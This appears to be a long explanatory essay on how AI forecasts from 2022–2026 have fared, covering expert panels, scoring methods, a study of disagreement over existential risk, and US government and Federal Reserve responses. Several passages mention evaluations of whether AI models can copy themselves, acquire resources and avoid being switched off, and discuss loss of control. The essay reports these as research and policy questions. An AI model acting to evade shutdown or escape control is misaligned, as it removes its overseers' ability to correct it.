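The rules don't explain why an older forecast was wrong. Todd reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. Todd, who had written that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

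### How LEAP's panel changed its mind

Wave 8 of LEAP, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the panel's first survey nine months earlier. The question uses a scale from the election forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10.

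| Average expected level for AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters, whose 2022 forecasts on AI benchmarks had been furthest below the experts', moved almost twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up. These are average changes, and individual forecasts moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level, 11% lowered it by that much, and the rest stayed close to their first answer.

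The panel still expected AGI to be fairly far off. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outdo 90% of professionals at almost all the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

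Ideally, forecasters can't predict which way they will revise their estimates, because someone who expects to hold a higher estimate next year has reason to raise it today. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have reacted too slowly to the evidence, although a series of surprises could produce the same pattern. Wave 8 came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so its AGI forecasts may already be out of date.

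### Which 2030 scenario does December 2026 resemble?

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Comparing them with AI at the end of 2026 gives an early indication of which forecasts are likely to be wrong.

| | Abilities by December 2026 | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI completes half of METR's tasks that take people up to 27 hours | between slow and moderate |
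| Mathematical research | AI settles problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, in one case within days | rapid |
| Laboratory research | little evidence of automated labs that quickly improve physical products | slow |
| Household robots | no evidence from METR's tests or the mathematical results, which involve no physical work | slow at most |

In software, the slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of one-day freelance jobs, which the METR results suggest it can. The moderate scenario requires it to handle almost all jobs of up to five days. Completing half of METR's 27-hour tasks is well short of that, and freelance clients' requests are messier than METR's tests.

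The Navier–Stokes result probably also meets the scenarios' limit on cost. Willison estimates that the agents' output on all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in that output, so its share of the cost would be about $6.5 million. That would pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for 43 years, and there is no sign that one mathematician working alone would have solved the problem in that time.

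AI progress seems closest to the moderate scenario for work on computers and to the slow scenario for work in the physical world. The slow scenario's claim that AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways is already false for mathematics. AI is unlikely to lose these abilities, so the slow scenario can be the best description in 2030 only if robots and laboratories are weighted heavily. Economists gave that scenario a 38.6% chance, which now looks too high.

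Scoring LEAP's own scenario forecasts in 2030 will need care because they are not probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) points out that the panel was asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario, but the institute at first presented the answers as probabilities. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average answer for rapid would be 23%, even though rapid would have no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute later revised its report.

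### Radiologists, automation and company leaders

Public predictions are harder to score than survey answers because speakers seldom give a probability and often leave the deadline vague. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent predictions and grades them against published evidence. The table includes several of its grades, along with other forecasts by economists and company leaders.

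| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | deep learning will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021 | missed |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human | end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | end of 2025 | missed, according to the ledger |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | end of 2025 | missed |
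| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium Prize problem | mid-2026 | missed, but OpenAI solved one in September |
| Mustafa Suleyman | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | open |
| Amodei | AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | March to September 2027 | open |
| Amodei | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | open |
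| Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne | 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation | "perhaps a decade or two" from 2013 | open |
| Daron Acemoglu | AI raises productivity by less than 0.53% | 2034 | open |

In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, and he advised against training more of them. The advice was bad, because the US still has too few radiologists even though their number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The prediction was closer to the truth, since AI can now outperform doctors at reading some scans, but this came later than he expected and did not make radiologists unnecessary. His grade in the ledger is based on the number of radiologists, which he never explicitly forecast.

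Frey and Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47% of jobs were in occupations that computers could potentially take over. They are often misquoted as having predicted that those jobs would disappear, but they didn't estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Unemployment of 4.2% in June 2026 therefore doesn't refute their estimate, though it counts against the misquoted version. Even in 2033, checking the estimate will require someone to judge what computers could do in hundreds of occupations.

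Only one of the five forecasts settled in the ledger by September 2026 came true, while Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The findings differ partly because they use different standards. The ledger counts a forecast as missed if the deadline passes, while Todd looks at how late the event was. He finds that what leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18. For example, Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. A different company solved one a few months later than he suggested, but the researchers who expected to wait until 2054 were much further off. The ledger's forecasts are also the most prominent ones, which are likely to be bolder than most.

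Deadlines matter to anyone planning for a harm, but missing by a year is a smaller error than missing by decades. The same applies to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two people who worked on the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

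In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was five months ahead of the scenario in speeding up research. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The 2027 forecast is also unresolved, and it will be one of the clearest tests of people who expect very fast progress.

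### Being wrong about abilities and being wrong about harm

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Hinton overestimated AI's effect on radiology because he inferred what would happen to the profession from what a machine would be able to do.

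The economists' growth forecasts show how little a mistake about abilities can matter. Suppose they should have given slow progress no chance at all and moderate progress 86%. With their own growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall forecast to 2030 would be:

0.86 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.7%

That is only 0.2 percentage points above their actual forecast. They would be badly wrong about growth only if they were also wrong about how the economy responds to better AI, which the Riemann hypothesis doesn't test.

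LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If all the extinction risk comes from futures with AGI, and its arrival date makes no difference, becoming certain that AGI will arrive by then would raise their risk estimate by a quarter. The same increase would raise the tournament superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 0.48%, still far below the experts' estimate. The increase could be much larger if early arrival makes AI more dangerous, as LEAP's panel believes.

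The only forecast listed as a success in the ledger was about the speed of AI progress, not its danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky won, which supports his view of how fast AI can improve at mathematics but not his view of what superintelligence would do. Christiano expected slower progress but still thought the risk was large, and had put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future at about 50%.

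The missed forecasts matter most for people whose low estimates of risk depended on AI remaining weak. If a researcher saw little danger before the 2050s because they expected AI to do no original science until then, that argument no longer holds, at least for mathematics. The proofs provide almost no evidence about whether safeguards will work, so they give little reason to revise estimates that are low because of confidence in safeguards.

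## Ways to judge forecasts that cannot yet be checked

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a 2100 forecast in time to use it, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. The best evidence about long-range forecasting comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which tested experts over 25 years. At that range, the experts still beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some types of question, but they were much less accurate than over the first two years. Forecasts for 2100 cover a period three times as long and concern something that has never happened, so researchers have tried several indirect ways of judging them.

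### An argument between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. It wanted to know why the two sides of its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

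The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's position.

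The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
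| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups also differed widely on how likely it was that 60% of humanity would die, so the strict definition doesn't explain their disagreement. They agreed that AI would outperform people at most thinking work this century, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how soon.

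The groups' forecasts were much closer for severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The study changed both the outcomes and the time horizon, so some of the agreement may come from the wider range of harms as well as the longer period. A forecast for the next thousand years is even harder to check than one for 2100.

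### Why the two sides barely moved

The fall from 25% to 20% overstates how much the sceptics persuaded anyone. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the sceptics and the concerned group disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for each side's best arguments, their lists were similar. Both knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require a long chain of things to go wrong. But some of the concerned group thought that survival required a long chain of things to go right. If a catastrophe takes five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%. If survival takes five such steps, the probability of catastrophe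 is about 97%. The result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

The groups also started with different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

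Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this last difference reflects badly on the concerned group. One suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than saying it has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this argument is wrong too. The reply would be more convincing if good short-run forecasters had proved more reliable about distant risks, but nobody has been able to test that.

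Forecasting can't settle some disagreements. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides the arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An experiment can test a factual or causal premise, but not a moral one, such as how much weight people should give future generations.

### Questions that would change minds

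The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change people's estimates, nearly all of them due to be settled by 2030. They picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for more careful ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. A question is useful if its answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate a lot.

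The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
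|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise of about 22%, the researchers expected learning the answer to shrink the gap by only about 1 point, or 5%. Nearly all of that would come from Yael lowering her estimate, because if the finding is less likely than she thinks, she will probably get the reassuring answer.

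Many popular topics mattered even less. Whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic would put the risk of extinction at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly *less* worried than if it didn't. So the 2026 proofs would probably have changed few of these people's minds about extinction.

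For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates. The sceptics' median wouldn't change in that case, but it would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but if everyone waits for colleagues to change their minds first, new evidence will have little effect on anyone.

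The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly events by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the version that took about an hour. Both answers are defensible, because such disasters would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it.

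### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The 2022 tournament gave bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It produces a score within weeks, even for a question about 2100. The hope is that people who can't consult each other will try to work out the true answer, because that is the best guide to what other careful people will say.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that the method has worked elsewhere. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first assumption holds for extinction, because there is little evidence to study.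 The second has become weaker since the tournament, because forecasters can now copy its published medians.

The score also can't detect an error that the whole panel shares. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects everyone else to say 1% will score best by saying 1%.

LEAP's scenario question, which asked for shares of the panel and not for probabilities, shows how easily people can mistake a prediction about a panel for a prediction about the world. Suppose that Gita, an invented panellist, gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her beliefs give different answers to similar questions:

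Chance that progress is rapid: 20%

Average share of the panel choosing "rapid": 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Most likely share: 10%

She should answer 26% if the institute scores her by squared error and 10% if it scores her by absolute error, though neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

The institute's corrected report says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", not that the average expert gives that scenario a 23% chance. Connacher Murphy of the institute also agreed that the institute should have described the scenario as the "best matching" one, since progress might not fit any of the three exactly.

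Some panellists may have answered with a probability anyway, so correcting the description doesn't fix the data. The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel, since a vote in 2030 can be counted and "rapid progress" can't. If it had asked separately for the expected vote and the probability, it would have had a forecast it could score and a clear record of what people believed.

Even logically equivalent questions can produce different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for its probability within a given number of years. The answers differed on every forecasting question, so the paper averaged the two versions. The average doesn't show which version is closer to what people believe.

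### Which past events count

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. For extinction, almost everything depends on which cases count as comparable.

A simple rule for estimating the chance of a rare event is to add 1 to the number of times it has happened, then divide by the number of opportunities plus 2. The table applies this rule to three kinds of history. The counts for technologies and species are invented.

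| Comparison | Record | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | none in about 300,000 years | 0.025% by 2100 |
| Major new technologies | none in 100 | 1% for the next one |
| Species that meet a more intelligent one | 5 in 10 | 50% |

The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest, and more careful counting wouldn't remove the difference. The first two records are also biased towards survival, because nobody would be here to count if humanity had died out.

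Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur and how much damage they would do. Small AI accidents can't be extrapolated in the same way. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

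Base rates are more useful for milder harms. Cybercrime causes losses every year, so a forecaster can start from the trend and estimate how much AI will change it. The same method can't show whether developers will lose control of a system unlike any they have built.

### Chances far below 1%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people mostly treat very small risks as zero, but give them too much weight when asked about them.

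The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers listed other risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

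The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the survey which mattered more. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths may choose a number in the millions whatever the format. To separate the effects, researchers would have to give some people the examples with percentages and others the "1 in X" format without examples. Experts and superforecasters should be harder to influence, because they have more practice with probabilities or have already thought about AI risk. But even an effect one-thousandth as strong would lower the tournament experts' 3% estimate of extinction from AI to about 0.005%.

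Other research confirms that format matters, though usually much less. In the Scottish study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates when asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when asked for a percentage. Frequencies can have the opposite effect on people who read a risk rather than estimate it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people rated the same risk about 30 points higher when they read it as "1 in x" than as a percentage. A format that lowers people's estimates may therefore make the published result more frightening.

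The answer scale can also erase the differences that researchers want to measure. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants could enter only whole percentages, although some of the risks were 0.1% or 0.01%. A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% would have to enter 0% or 1% on such a scale.

### Signs to look for by 2030

Economic models make predictions that people can check much sooner. AI Frontiers proposes several measures to distinguish forecasts of modest effects from forecasts of transformation. The last column of the table adds some ways these measures could mislead.

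| Measure | If effects stay modest | If AI transforms the economy | Possible false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages by occupation | copywriters' pay falls, while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs | pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain | a higher minimum wage also narrows gaps |
| Adoption in regulated sectors | use levels off where licensing and liability get in the way | use accelerates in fields such as health care | a hospital that uses AI only for letters counts as an adopter |
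| Research output | output per researcher keeps falling | output grows with spending on computing, not with the number of researchers | AI makes patent applications cheaper to write |

In May 2026, all three measures supported forecasts of modest effects. Pay gaps weren't shrinking, Census data showed adoption below 10% in most sectors, and research productivity wasn't rising. AI Frontiers noted that forecasts of explosive growth are about later years, so these results don't refute them.

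The other side has since gained some support from mathematics, where OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem with a few days of computing. If the change spreads beyond mathematics, clinical trials should succeed more often and projects should take less time to reach their first patent filing. Clinical trials are the better test, since AI can produce more patents without producing better medicines.

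These measures would help settle the dispute about growth and jobs, but would do little to settle the one about extinction. AI could transform the economy safely, or it could help someone start a pandemic before it visibly affected wages. METR's tests of whether models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown are more relevant to the risk of extinction.

### How far one result should move people

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

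new odds = old odds × P(result if a catastrophe is coming) / P(result if it isn't)

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and a worrier puts it at 20%. Both think METR has an 80% chance of finding the dangerous abilities by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Finding them would multiply each person's odds of catastrophe by 4, and not finding them by then would divide those odds by 4.

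| | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.12% | 20% |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.5% | 50% |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.03% | 6% |

The finding would change the worrier's estimate by 30 percentage points and the sceptic's by less than half a point, although both treat it as equally strong evidence. Whatever the result, the worrier's odds stay about 200 times as high as the sceptic's. Four independent findings of this strength would be needed to bring the sceptic to about 24%, and they would put the worrier above 98%.

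Findings about AI are rarely independent. A model that can copy itself is probably also good at acquiring resources, so counting the two abilities as separate evidence would exaggerate the risk. The 2023 study didn't cover how people would respond to several findings together.

People may also disagree about what a finding means. Some of the concerned group said they would be less worried if METR found these abilities by 2030, because that would show the tests could give warning in time. Others would be more worried because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner. Agreeing on the two probabilities in the formula beforehand would at least make it harder for either side to reinterpret the result afterwards.

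### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on a guess. Insurers can justify their estimates with past accidents, and astronomers can justify theirs with physics. Forecasters of extinction have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

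A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster judges rare events well either, because errors about them barely change ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. A person could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk for a whole career, and nobody could tell from their score.

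They suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can help policymakers even for unique or rare events. She adds that they complement scenario planning and show who has been consistently right about AI progress. This defends forecasts for 2030 well, but it doesn't answer the objection that a good record on AI progress is little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

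A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make things worse. A policy should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

A decision about a safety measure implies a judgment about the risk, even if nobody gives a number. If a life is valued at $10 million, a government that rejects a measure costing $100 per person is acting as if the measure would reduce each person's risk of death by less than 1 in 100,000. The government doesn't need a precise estimate, only a view on whether the reduction is above or below that threshold.

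The 2023 study shows how much disagreement such a decision can tolerate. If a measure removed a tenth of the risk of everyone dying, it would be worth about $1,200 per person even at the sceptics' 0.12%:

0.12% × 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $1,200

Both groups should therefore support a measure that costs $100 per person and works this well, though they could still disagree about halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that 0.12% is a guess and that no measure has been shown to remove a tenth of the risk. This objection is strongest against expensive restrictions that depend on a single high estimate, and weaker against cheap precautions, which can be worthwhile even if the sceptics' estimate is ten times too high.

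## What governments and central banks make of the estimates

Budget offices and central banks have to plan before forecasters agree. A budget office needs a single forecast of growth and jobs to project taxes and spending, while a central bank can prepare for several possible outcomes.

### The budget forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that the US economy will stay close to recent trends. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), it projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It expects unemployment to fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032. It also expects labour force participation to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, which it attributes to the changing make-up of the population.

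CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds growth back. According to Fortune (2026), the agency expects AI to make output 1% higher by 2036. Congress is therefore planning with a figure close to that of Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic of large economic gains from AI, who estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93–1.16% over ten years if investment rises modestly.

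CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that the CBO had never included such an adjustment for AI. It warns that politicians are counting on the gains to offset the costs of trade barriers and immigration limits. The adjustment is too small to do much damage if it proves wrong. The CBO expects federal debt to reach 120% of GDP in 2036. If output were 1% lower, the same debt would be about 121% of GDP, and the lost tax revenue would add roughly another point.

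Officials who expect much higher growth than the CBO does are taking a larger risk. The reporters Lawder and Cowan write that Trump administration officials projected growth of 3–4% for 2026, compared with the CBO's 2.2%. The officials based part of their optimism on the construction of factories and data centres, which raises GDP whether or not AI later makes workers more productive.

The CBO's forecast is the middle of a range of possible outcomes, so it doesn't rule out the mass unemployment that Amodei warns about. Even for 2026, the agency gave only a two-thirds chance that unemployment would be between 3.9% and 5.4%.

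In 2024, International Monetary Fund staff estimated that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in rich countries. These figures measure exposure, like the one Acemoglu starts from, and the staff thought that around half of the exposed jobs in rich countries could benefit from AI.

### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), described three possible futures in a speech on November 16, 2026. The table is based on the account in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

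| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits workers and owners widely | stays above its long-run average | close to full employment |
| AI displaces many workers | above its long-run average | higher than at full employment |
| AI disappoints investors | slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | rises more notably as share prices fall |

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and gave no probabilities. Unemployment rises in two of them, in one because AI replaces workers and in the other because AI doesn't work well enough. A jump in unemployment in 2027 would therefore not be enough to show that Amodei was right. Economists would also have to check whether output per worker was rising quickly, as it should be if machines were replacing people.

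Another Fed official, Michael Barr, had already gone further in a February speech. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reports that he also set out three scenarios. In the mildest, AI spreads gradually enough to avoid widespread joblessness, as personal computers did. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in another, a "jobless boom" leaves a significant part of the population "essentially unemployable".

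Fed officials also disagree about what AI means for prices and interest rates. Warsh has argued that AI will let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which could allow lower rates. Many of his colleagues worry that data centres are pushing up the prices of chips, electricity and copper (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Vice Chair Philip Jefferson added that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. These views can all be right, because companies build the data centres first and any productivity gains come later.

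In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI-related price increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation, while the effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI. They expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually, and think most of the labour market's adjustment is probably still ahead.

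### Where the scientists advising governments disagree

Central banks say little about mass deaths or loss of control over AI. The main official document on those dangers is the *International AI Safety Report*, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, written by more than 100 experts and backed by about 30 governments.

The 2026 edition, published in February, sets out disagreements instead of averaging them into one probability. Some of the economists it cites expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Experts also differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. According to the report, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that would make this possible, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision.

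They also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprotected.

### Two positions in Washington

The Trump administration at first treated early rules as a greater danger than AI itself. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump objected that the order would slow innovation and hand China the lead.

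Allies outside government say more directly that the fears are overblown. Stephen Moore, co-founder of the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, titled a report "Boomsday Not Doomsday". Moore expects AI to raise productivity and move workers into more valuable roles, according to *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach* (Compton, 2026).

The argument about China doesn't depend on a low estimate of the risk. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still oppose American limits if they thought Chinese companies would soon build the same systems anyway.

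Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who take the opposite position, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

Sanders is also worried about jobs. Tawil cites a report from Sanders's office, whose staff used ChatGPT to estimate that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. That is about ten times the ten million jobs that Karger and colleagues attribute to rapid progress by 2050, but the two numbers measure different things. A worker who finds another job after being replaced by AI would count in Sanders's total but not in the economists'.

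The term "super intelligence" now causes confusion. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use it for AI, so Warsh's speech applied it to the technology that offices already have. The superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban would be much more capable.

### What the government did in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies then had to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review, which would give the government access up to 30 days before release.

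Ten days later, the government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had predicted this. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that the voluntary programme has become a system in which developers need advance approval.

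Outsiders can't check how the government judges a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that officials completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

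An administration that opposed regulation restricted some of the most capable American models within a month of signing the order. That suggests officials took the danger of cyberattacks seriously enough to accept a commercial cost. We can infer very little from it about their views on the risk of extinction, because the order's test is about hacking.

Germany is also starting with cybersecurity. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the German National Security Council's decision to create an AI safety institute refers mainly to cybersecurity risks, although a government official has since suggested a broader role. Hacking is a natural place to start because testers can already measure it, while they have no comparable test for the chance that democracy collapses.

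Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of any of the most capable models to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

### Forecasts of further restrictions

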